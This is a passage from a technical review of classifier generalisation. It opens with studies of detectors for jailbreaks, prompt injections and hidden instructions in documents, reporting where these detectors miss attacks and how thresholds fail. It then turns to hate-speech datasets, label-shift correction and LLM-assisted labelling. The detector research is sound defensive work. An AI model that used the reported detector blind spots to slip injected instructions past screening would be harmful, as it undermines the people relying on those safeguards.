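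### Seventeen tests of a prompt classifier

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran both kinds of test on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets. The datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules), prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information. The harmless prompts include questions, instructions and business emails. Two datasets of password extraction had the same set-up, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 to hold out.

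Each classifier is a logistic regression, but its features are a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes the prompt. Fomin used four models from Meta, Google and Alibaba:

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

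Fomin gives the losses as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply nearly 17. The true losses for the last three models may be slightly larger, because Fomin used accuracy on the held-out datasets to choose a layer from each model.

An ordinary test set gave no more warning than cross-validation, with an AUC of 0.997 for Llama. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare the two kinds of accuracy for each:

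| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, injections) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

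The two columns use different prompts from each dataset, so the small differences in the last two rows mean little. The results also depend on the model. The Llama classifier detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the classifier based on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

Some of the fall in AUC may come from pooling scores. A dataset with only one class has no AUC, so Fomin pooled the scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier generally gives lower scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even if both rank prompts well.

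### Datasets with only one class

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. In these datasets, anything that reveals a prompt's source also reveals its label. Suppose a program could identify the source of every prompt but had no way to detect attacks, and scored each prompt by the malicious share of its dataset. Based on the datasets' sizes and class shares, its accuracy would be about 90% and its AUC about 0.97. That AUC is well above the 0.912 that the Llama classifier achieved on held-out datasets, yet the program would do no better than chance on a dataset it had never seen.

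A classifier can easily recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained one that was right 96.6% of the time using features extracted from the activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. With the raw activations, which the main Llama classifier uses, accuracy was 89.1%.

The Enron emails suggest how this knowledge can mislead a classifier. A classifier trained on them learns that business emails are harmless. When they are left out, many of the emails in the training data come from two datasets of attacks hidden in emails and other documents. The classifier then flags 17% of the Enron emails, probably in part because it has learned to treat emails as suspicious.

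Fomin checked whether single-class datasets explain the whole loss by measuring the loss on mixed datasets alone. After excluding BIPIA, a dataset of attacks hidden in documents that is 95% malicious, the average loss on the other five was still 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. However, Fomin also gives an average loss of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, which conflicts with the main results. The Llama classifier in those results has an accuracy of 63.1% on BIPIA, so it can't have lost more than 36.9 points there, and it lost less on the others. The check seems to use a different version of the classifier. Even without this check, the losses on Jayavibhav and Qualifire in the table support the conclusion that single-class datasets don't explain the whole loss.

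To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, each ideally standing for one concept. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.4 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.2. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The share depends a lot on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

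Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts differed clearly in frequency between malicious and harmless prompts, so anyone who checked only frequency would have taken them for good evidence. One of the six kept 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

However, a useful feature can have low retention. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in tool output, a feature that detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Removing all 14 features changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the loss. Conflicting labels could also contribute, since some datasets count any harmful request as malicious and others focus on attempts to override instructions.

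The loss also depends on which datasets remain in the training data. Two of the 17 consist of harmful requests, and accuracy on them was 71% when Fomin held out one at a time but 45% with both held out. A developer who expects a new kind of attack should hold out every dataset that resembles it.

### A threshold fixed in advance

A user has to choose a threshold before the new texts arrive. In Fomin's held-out tests, the best threshold was 0.01 for two datasets and 0.73 for another. Researchers often avoid this difficulty by choosing the threshold on the test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which compares prompt injection detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, acknowledges that choosing the threshold this way favours the detectors.

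*Gate AI* (2026) describes a simple check for developers with several datasets. They find the threshold that gives a chosen false positive rate, such as 1%, on each dataset. If these thresholds are close together, one threshold can work for all the datasets.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three published prompt-injection detectors (one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2) and a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was asked whether each text contained an injection. Biswas set each model's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of the harmless prompts in the Deepset data, then applied the same threshold to other texts. Each table cell gives recall, then the false positive rate.

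| Test texts | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard, 86M | Prompt Guard, 22M | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset prompts | 45.2% / 1.0% | 46.8% / 1.0% | 16.3% / 1.0% | 68.8% / 1.0% |
| Documents, some with hidden scams or misinformation | 35.0% / 39.7% | 78.3% / 14.5% | 10.0% / 2.7% | 53.3% / 0.1% |
| Documents, some with hidden instructions that change the output | 30.7% / 39.7% | 30.7% / 14.5% | 3.3% / 2.7% | 19.5% / 0.1% |
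| Prompts, some of them jailbreaks | 86.4% / 1.3% | 99.0% / 16.6% | 91.7% / 19.6% | 91.9% / 8.8% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | – / 46.0% | – / 19.2% | – / 13.0% | – / 2.9% |

The false positive rate of 1% became anything from 0.1% to 46%. On documents with hidden instructions, Qwen missed four fifths of the attacks despite an AUC of 0.909, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. ProtectAI flagged these attacks less often than it flagged harmless documents, so no ordinary threshold adjustment would make it useful there. Even a threshold chosen using labels from the target dataset can fail. Shire and Kim found that one detector could not catch half of the attacks at any threshold that kept its false positive rate on difficult harmless prompts at or below 5%.

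Many users also read a score as a probability, which is safe only if the classifier is well calibrated. Among texts with a score near 0.8, about 80% should then be positive. The expected calibration error sorts N texts into groups by score and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in group b − share of positives in group b|

where n_b is the number of texts in group b. The larger Prompt Guard has an error of only 0.062 on documents with hidden scams or misinformation. But just 60 of these 838 documents contain an attack, so a program that gave every document a score of 0 would do almost as well, with an error of 0.072.

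Biswas therefore recalculated the error for the attacks alone and got 0.907, which means that their average score was 0.093. But this error can be high even for a perfectly calibrated program, such as one that gave every document a score of 0.072, whose error on the attacks alone would be 0.928. Still, with an average of 0.093, at most 19% of the attacks can have scored 0.5 or more, so the common threshold of 0.5 would have missed at least 81% of them. The detector found 78% with its threshold of 0.004.

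The study's main finding is that the detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of at least 0.99 of being harmless, but the low thresholds of the three published detectors nearly guarantee this result. For example, any attack that the larger Prompt Guard misses must have a score below 0.004.

A more informative test measures what share of the texts a detector lets through are attacks. On documents with hidden instructions, the larger Prompt Guard let through about 770, and 104 of them (13.5%) contained an attack, although each had a score below 0.4%. If only 1% of the documents contained attacks, about 0.8% of those let through would contain one, roughly twice the share that the highest of these scores suggests. As with the overconfident detectors of AI-generated text, a user could not have spotted the errors from the scores.

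To check that the missed attacks were not just labelling errors, Biswas also gave all 210 documents containing attacks to two small language models. The attacks worked 41% of the time on one model and 43% on the other. The three published detectors missed between 53% and 98% of the attacks that worked.

### Do better in-dataset scores mean better scores elsewhere?

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue samples from a new hospital or program code from a new project. Performance fell on all ten, but the researchers had chosen them for their large drops. The paper also describes real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including some between product categories on Amazon and between users on Yelp. The collection therefore shows how much a shift can reduce performance, but it cannot be used to estimate how often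 this happens.

Its results for text also need careful interpretation. A classifier of toxic comments had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but 56.0% on the worst group of comments, defined partly by the demographic group they mention. A classifier of Amazon reviews averaged 71.9%, but 53.8% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile of accuracy. Both comparisons are between an average and the low end of a range, so some gap would appear even without a shift. For reviewers with low accuracy, Koh and colleagues found similar results whether or not the training data included those reviewers.

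A better comparison is to replace some of the source training texts with the same number of labelled target texts, then test on the target. If the score recovers, the original drop wasn't simply because the target was harder, and one classifier can serve both datasets. For satellite images, this replacement raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. If a text classifier's score doesn't recover, conflicting labels are one possible reason.

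Developers can still use source accuracy to pick the best of several classifiers when all of them do worse on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and compared their accuracy on source and target data. Accuracy fell on the target data, but the models that did best on the source also did best there. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the results usually fell close to a straight line. In eight of the ten pairs of datasets they list, the line explained over 97% of the variation in target accuracy.

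The AI-text detectors that ranked in opposite orders on their own datasets and on others don't contradict this, because each was trained on a different dataset. Miller and colleagues compared models trained on the same source, and some of the datasets they tested on were made in nearly the same way as that source. They also found exceptions. On tissue samples from a new hospital, the accuracy of models that scored 95% on the source ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%.

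Later studies found more exceptions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that the pattern disappeared when the training data had both a shortcut (the colour of handwritten digits) and wrong labels, and the models had memorised those labels. The pattern remained when training stopped earlier. Hate speech datasets often have shortcuts and wrong labels too, so their users have reason to be cautious.

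In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard target datasets for groups of similar examples that behave differently from the whole. They found groups, sometimes containing more than half of the examples, in which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, most leading test collections still show a straight-line relationship between source and target accuracy because the shortcuts in them don't change in ways that would hurt a classifier.

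A good result on one new dataset also doesn't reliably predict a good result on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained two families of language models to judge the logical relation between two sentences, and tested them on seven other datasets throughout training. They compared each score on a new dataset with the score predicted from the model's in-dataset performance at the same point in training. If some models handled new data better in general, those that beat the prediction on one new dataset would tend to beat it on the others, but the study found no such pattern. The largest OPT model had an accuracy of 96.1% on its own dataset, 86.0% on one new dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

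Developers without target labels can measure how often two of their classifiers agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* found that whenever neural networks' accuracy on the target is linearly related to their accuracy on the source, their agreement is too, so developers can use agreement to estimate accuracy on the target. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement stays higher than predicted when the data contain shortcuts, because two classifiers that rely on the same shortcut make the same mistakes. Agreement also can't reveal that the target's annotators follow different rules, because it doesn't use their labels.

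### Auditing a classifier on the target itself

The most direct test is to run the classifier on the texts it is meant for and have people label a sample. They should follow the annotation guidelines for those texts and shouldn't see the classifier's scores.

Precision is fairly cheap to measure, because it requires labels only for flagged texts. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus m around a precision near p, the number of texts is

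n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p = 0.8 and m = 0.05, n is 246.

Measuring recall requires labelling many more texts when positives are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, 10,000 random texts contain only about 100 positives, enough to estimate a recall near 0.8 to within 8 percentage points. Estimating it to within 5 points takes 246 positives, or about 24,600 random texts.

Sampling by score can reduce the work. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts and the classifier flags those with a score of at least 0.5. The auditors sample each range of scores separately, then scale up what they find:

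| Score | Posts | Labelled | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1,000 | 250 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,500 | 30 | 180 |
| Below 0.1 | 90,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 800/980, or 0.82. But when auditors find no positives among n texts, the true share of positives could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The bottom row could therefore contain as many as 270 positives, which would lower recall to 0.64. If the auditors labelled 10,000 of these posts and still found none, the limit would fall to 27 positives and the lowest plausible recall would be 0.79, ignoring sampling error in the other rows. Positives that a classifier confidently labels as negative fall in this bottom row, where finding them takes the most labelling.

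Auditors' mistakes also do the most harm there. If they wrongly marked three of the 1,000 lowest-scoring posts as positive, the estimate would gain 270 positives that don't exist. A second person should check every positive found in that row.

Auditors can use half of the labelled texts to choose a new threshold and the other half to test it. Relabelling a few hundred of these texts under the source dataset's guidelines would show how much of the loss in performance comes from different labelling rules.

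### What to report

Developers should report the prevalence in each dataset along with recall and the false positive rate, so that readers can work out the precision for their own texts. Shire and Kim did this for one prompt injection detector. Its precision would be 0.893 if one text in ten were an attack, but 0.070 if one in a thousand were. Developers can also report calibrated F1 as a single figure for comparing datasets.

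The report should also give the AUC for every held-out dataset that contains both classes, the threshold, and which texts the developers used to choose the threshold. For two datasets A and B, it should give the results of training on A and testing on B, and of training on B and testing on A. Each result should appear next to the score of a classifier trained on the target dataset.

Finally, developers should remove duplicates across all the datasets before dividing them, and report how many they found. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, and all of these were harmless prompts. Fomin says that leave-one-dataset-out testing eliminates this leak, but copies of the held-out texts remain in the other datasets. Biswas removed duplicates within and across datasets before scoring and found no near-duplicates shared between sources.

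## What reduces the loss on a new dataset?

A remedy helps only if it addresses what changed between the source and target datasets. Changing the classifier's threshold can account for a different share of positive texts, but it does not help the classifier learn to recognise unfamiliar kinds of abuse. Training on more varied texts can help with that, but it does not resolve disagreements over what counts as hateful.

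### Correcting for a different prevalence

Under pure label shift, recall and the false positive rate stay fixed, so a developer can estimate the target's prevalence from unlabelled texts. Rearranging the earlier equation for the share of texts flagged gives

π = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 on held-out source texts, and it flags 15% of the target texts. The corrected estimate of the share of positives in the target texts is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 1/14, or about 7%, which is less than half the share flagged. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, concludes that uncorrected counts are usable only if the prevalence is nearly the same as in the training data. Researchers have known about the problem since at least the 1960s.

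The next step is to reset the threshold. If the classifier's scores are correct probabilities for the source, then

target odds = source odds × [πₜ / (1 − πₜ)] / [πₛ / (1 − πₛ)]

where πₛ and πₜ are the prevalence in the source and the target. If half of the source texts were positive, the odds of a random text being positive have gone from 1:1 to 1:13, so the odds for every text must be divided by 13. A score of 0.5 now means a 7% chance of being positive. A text needs a score of 13/14, or 0.93, to have an even chance, so the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.93.

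That threshold gives both kinds of error equal weight. If a missed positive has weight a and a wrongly flagged negative has weight b, the best rule is to flag texts whose probability of being positive exceeds b / (a + b). When a miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold is 0.2 on the target, or 0.76 on the old scores.

Lipton and colleagues extend the estimate to any number of classes. The share of target texts that the classifier puts in class i is

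q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i ∣ y = j) q(y = j)

The source confusion matrix gives each p(ŷ = i ∣ y = j), so only the target's class shares q(y = j) remain to be solved for. The method requires that every class in the target also occurs in the source, and that the confusion matrix can be inverted. With two classes, the matrix can be inverted only if recall and the false positive rate differ. The closer they are, the more the formula magnifies chance errors. An error of one percentage point in the share flagged changes the estimate by 1.4 points in the example, but by 10 points for a classifier with a recall of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.4.

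Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier, weighting each source text by its class's share of the target divided by that class's share of the source. In the example, each positive text would count as 1/7 of a text and each negative text as 13/7.

In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the scores themselves instead of counting flags. It is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), which *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out as follows:

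1. Start with the source prevalence as the estimate for the target.
2. Adjust every target text's probability to the current estimate, using the odds formula above.
3. Take the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the classifier in the example gives only two scores, 0.89 for flagged texts and 0.18 for the rest, which are the correct probabilities in its balanced source. EM's estimate starts at 50%, falls to 29%, 18% and 14%, and eventually settles at 7%, as before. With a finer range of scores, EM uses more information than the confusion matrix contains.

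*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that EM gives the best results in experiments when researchers first calibrate the classifier. But EM is guaranteed to find the true prevalence only if the calibration is perfect, and it also needs a reasonably accurate classifier.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested EM under favourable conditions, resampling labelled datasets so that only the class mix changed. They applied it to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for any set of options without training on the task. On HateXplain, Jev was badly overconfident. It gave 45.5% of the posts a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 67.4% of those answers were correct. Its expected calibration error was 0.279 before any shift. EM lowered the error under shift by 1.8 points, far less than recalibrating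 with labelled texts did.

Both methods give wrong answers if the classifier's error rates have changed. In each row below, the classifier flags about 15% of the target texts, so a developer who relies on the source rates would estimate a prevalence of 7% every time.

| Recall on the target | False positive rate on the target | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 7% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 13% |
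| 0.80 | 0.05 | 13% |
| 0.80 | 0.14 | 2% |

Occasionally an impossible result reveals the problem. If the classifier flagged only 8% of a large target dataset, the formula would give a prevalence of −3%. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested six ways of estimating prevalence and found that none handled every kind of shift they simulated. The correction is therefore better suited to a platform that tracks its own posts under fixed guidelines than to moving a classifier between two teams' datasets.

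### Training on more varied texts

When the target contains unfamiliar kinds of text, an obvious remedy is to train on several datasets at once. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, combined 13 datasets of English tweets and converted their labels to hateful or not. They compared classifiers trained on the full pool with those trained on each dataset alone. To check whether any gain came only from more data, they also trained classifiers on a sample of the pool the same size as the best single dataset. The table gives the average macro-F1 on 12 test sets, on a scale of 0 to 100. BERTweet and TimeLMs are BERT-style models trained on tweets.

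| Model | Best single dataset | Pooled sample of the same size | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| TimeLMs | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| BERT | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 |

The pooled classifiers do better in every comparison, but like the merged cyberbullying classifier, they had trained on part of every dataset in the test, while the others had trained on only one. The small pooled samples, meant to control for size, had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, which the single datasets did not, so class balance may explain some of the gain. The averages also depend heavily on one test set, which covers prejudice against East Asians and in which 97% of tweets are hateful. Without it, the small pooled samples would be no better than the best single dataset for TimeLMs (65.4 against 65.7) or RoBERTa (63.6 against 63.9).

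Antypas and Camacho-Collados also collected new tweets from two awareness days in 2022. The full pool beat the best single dataset by at most 4 points on these tweets, while the small balanced samples beat the full pool by 7 to 22 points. The researchers take this as a sign that class balance matters. But only 20 of the 171 tweets are hateful, and one person labelled the whole set, so the result is very uncertain.

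Shubeli and colleagues ran a stricter test with three datasets: Davidson, HateXplain and HatEval. Classifiers trained on one dataset had an average AUC of 0.672 on the others. Training on two and testing on the third raised it to 0.731. Cutting the combined training data to the size of the largest single dataset lowered it only to 0.725, so nearly all of the gain came from having more varied data. Another method continued BERT's general language training on unlabelled texts from the target dataset before training it to classify. That raised the average to 0.711, but the gain ranged from 0.005 to 0.122 depending on the pair of datasets.

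Merging datasets usually means forcing different labelling schemes into two categories. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, avoided this by turning 36 English datasets into instructions with answers. Each instruction names the category, such as "hateful" or "sexist", so one model can learn several categories without treating them as the same. They trained a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters on about 650,000 examples, then repeated the training with each test dataset left out. The table gives macro-F1 for the main classification task in six datasets, and the average score over all 17 tasks.

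| Task | No extra training | Trained without this dataset | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny (AMI) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| Sexism (EDOS) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| Offensive language (OffensEval) | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Hateful, offensive or normal (HateXplain) | 46.8 | 60.1 | 69.5 |
| Hateful or offensive (HASOC) | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| Hatred of women or immigrants (HatEval) | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
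| Average of 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

On average, training on all the datasets gained 20 points, while training on all except the one being tested gained 6. The remaining 14 points required training texts from the same dataset as the test texts.

Training on the other datasets made the model worse at six of the 17 tasks. In three of those six, the model had to decide whether abuse was aimed at a specific target. The two labels for this decision are about equally common in HatEval's training data but split roughly 85 to 15 in HASOC and 88 to 12 in OffensEval, so Edman and colleagues suspect that the datasets differ in their guidelines or collection methods.

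More elaborate training methods may not add much, since careful ordinary training matched the best of them in the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

### Putting the definition in the prompt

Concept shift is harder to correct because the relation between texts and labels has changed in an unknown way, as *Shift Happens* (2021) points out. But if the team that labelled the new dataset has published its definition of the label, a developer can put that definition in a language model's instructions instead of training a classifier.

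Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested how much this helps. They broke 20 existing definitions into 14 elements, such as who the target is, which characteristics the attack concerns, and whether implicit hate counts. They then built 17 consistently worded definitions from these elements. They asked three language models to classify 3,901 texts from each of three datasets, with no definition, with the dataset's own definition, or with one of the 17 new ones. The scores are macro-F1.

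| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own | Best of the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama 3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| HateCheck | Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Learning from the Worst | Llama 3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Learning from the Worst | Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Learning from the Worst | Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
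| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama 3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

The dataset's own definition lowered the score in five of the nine cases, and by about a point on average. The scores in the last column are higher than a developer without labels could expect, because each is the best of 17 results on the test labels, and the developer would not know which definition to choose. Llama 3 did best on HateCheck without any definition, so the researchers suspected that the dataset was in its training data.

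The definitions also changed the kinds of errors the models made. With a definition, Llama 3 missed fewer hateful texts but flagged more harmless ones, while Mistral flagged fewer harmless ones.

Specific clauses had more predictable effects. Telling Mistral that attacks on someone's personality or opinions are not hate speech cut its error rate on misleading harmless texts from 34.8% to 23.3%, but raised it on difficult hateful texts. Even Llama 3, the best model, misclassified 94% of texts that condemn hate speech, apparently because they quote or mention hateful phrases.

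These experiments are a limited test of the remedy because the three datasets' definitions share much the same core. They cannot show how a model would perform if it had to switch, for example, between a policy that bans all slurs and one that allows some uses. A written definition may also describe poorly what the annotators did, as Korre and colleagues found when they had tweets relabelled under the Davidson definition.

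### Labels from a language model and from people

Labelled texts from the target can correct for a change in the texts and a change in the labelling rules at the same time. Shubeli and colleagues studied how many a developer needs, and whether a language model can supply some of them. They trained BERT on each of their three datasets and adapted it to each of the other two, using a pool of 2,671 to 5,000 target texts whose labels they withheld. They compared these methods:

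- **Self-training:** BERT labels the pool, and the researchers retrain it on the labels it is at least 85% confident in, for up to six rounds.
- **Direct use of LLaMA-3:** the language model scores the test texts itself.
- **Distillation:** BERT trains on the labels that LLaMA-3 is at least 85% confident in. BERT is much cheaper to run, so a platform might prefer it for everyday use.
- **Hybrid:** BERT trains on machine labels together with up to 2,000 human ones, which replace the machine labels wherever a text has both.

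The scores are AUC on target texts outside the pool. The second-to-last column gives the number of human labels at which a hybrid first beat the best method that used no human labels. The last column gives the best hybrid score with 2,000 human labels.

| Source → target | Source BERT | Self-training | LLaMA-3 | Distillation | Labels needed | Hybrid, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson → HatEval | 0.704 | 0.635 | 0.799 | 0.771 | 400 | 0.871 |
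| HatEval → Davidson | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.945 | 0.967 | 200 | 0.972 |
| Davidson → HateXplain | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.877 | 0.849 | 800 | 0.903 |
| HateXplain → Davidson | 0.612 | 0.585 | 0.945 | 0.966 | 200 | 0.971 |
| HatEval → HateXplain | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.877 | 0.844 | 800 | 0.899 |
| HateXplain → HatEval | 0.655 | 0.573 | 0.799 | 0.767 | 600 | 0.865 |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.647 | 0.874 | 0.861 | | 0.914 |

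Self-training reduced performance on average, lowering the AUC in three transfers and raising it in one. In the two transfers from HatEval, self-training never started because BERT's confidence scores were too low on every target text. The method adds no outside information about the target's labels, so BERT's high-confidence errors become training data.

LLaMA-3 did far better, and distillation preserved most of its advantage. Scores were highest on Davidson, partly because the researchers had discarded the offensive tweets that nobody had labelled as hate speech, which made the task fairly easy.

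Machine labels helped most when human labels were scarce. With 200 randomly chosen human labels, adding machine labels raised the mean AUC from 0.765 to 0.865. With 2,000, it rose from 0.891 to 0.899. The method of choosing texts for human labelling mattered less, changing the mean by under 0.01 at 200 labels. In the transfers to HateXplain, however, choosing the texts that LLaMA-3 was least sure about reduced the number of labels needed from 1,200 or 1,600 to 800. The mean of 0.914 is somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best hybrid for each transfer by its test score. The best single way of choosing texts reached 0.906.

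Iqbal and colleagues found a similar range for hate speech. DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, needed 100 to 250 HateXplain labels to beat Jev's macro-F1. That range understates how many labels were needed, because they also used 1,921 labelled posts to choose the classifier's settings. On another of their datasets, made up of requests to a voice assistant, DeBERTa did not clearly beat Jev even with all of the nearly 15,000 training labels.

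A high AUC does not mean that the machine labels were correct. LLaMA-3 mislabelled 35.2% of the HateXplain posts it labelled with confidence, and 99% of those errors were false positives. If these posts contain the same share of hate speech as the test set, LLaMA-3 labelled nearly 60% of the non-hateful ones as hateful. The prompt may be partly responsible, since all ten versions mention offensive language as well as hate. A BERT classifier trained on such labels could rank posts well and still flag far too many, so its users would need human labels to set the threshold. Where two teams' labelling rules conflict, adapting a classifier to the target dataset's labels will make it less accurate when judged by the source dataset's labels.

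Shubeli and colleagues took both the pool and the test texts for their main experiment from HatEval's training data. The gains disappeared on HatEval's official test set, where LLaMA-3's AUC was 0.763 and the one hybrid they tried scored lower at every budget. With 2,000 human labels, the hybrid reached 0.657 when starting from Davidson and 0.683 when starting from HateXplain. Texts containing certain hashtags and terms are labelled "hate speech" at different rates in the official training and test data, so BERT may have learned a pattern from the human labels in the training data that did not hold in the test data. This may also be why Edman and colleagues' model did slightly worse on HatEval after training on HatEval's own texts than with no extra training.

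LLaMA-3's training data may also have included these datasets, which were all public when Meta trained it. Those training data are secret, so the researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. The results were almost the same. OLMo-7B's own scores had a mean AUC of 0.873, and it again took 200 to 800 human labels to beat the best method that used none. But between 34% and 60% of the test texts from each dataset appear in OLMo's training data. OLMo was not consistently more accurate on those texts, but this does not show whether it had memorised some of them.

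For a cleaner test, they used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups, and removed every text that matched OLMo's training data. OLMo-7B still had an AUC of 0.870, so it could recognise hate speech it had not seen. No hybrid beat it with up to 2,000 human labels, although adding OLMo's labels to the human labels still raised the AUC by 0.054. The range of 200 to 800 therefore applies to those three datasets and may be too low for others.

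Labels from a weak language model can make a classifier worse. OLMo-1B, a smaller model, had an AUC of 0.357 on ToxiGen, which is worse than guessing. BERT's average AUC there fell from 0.632 before adaptation to 0.371 after training on OLMo-1B's labels. Adding 2,000 human labels raised it to 0.550 at best, while using 2,000 human labels without OLMo-1B's labels gave 0.800. Shubeli and colleagues note that a small labelled sample could have revealed the problem before any training.
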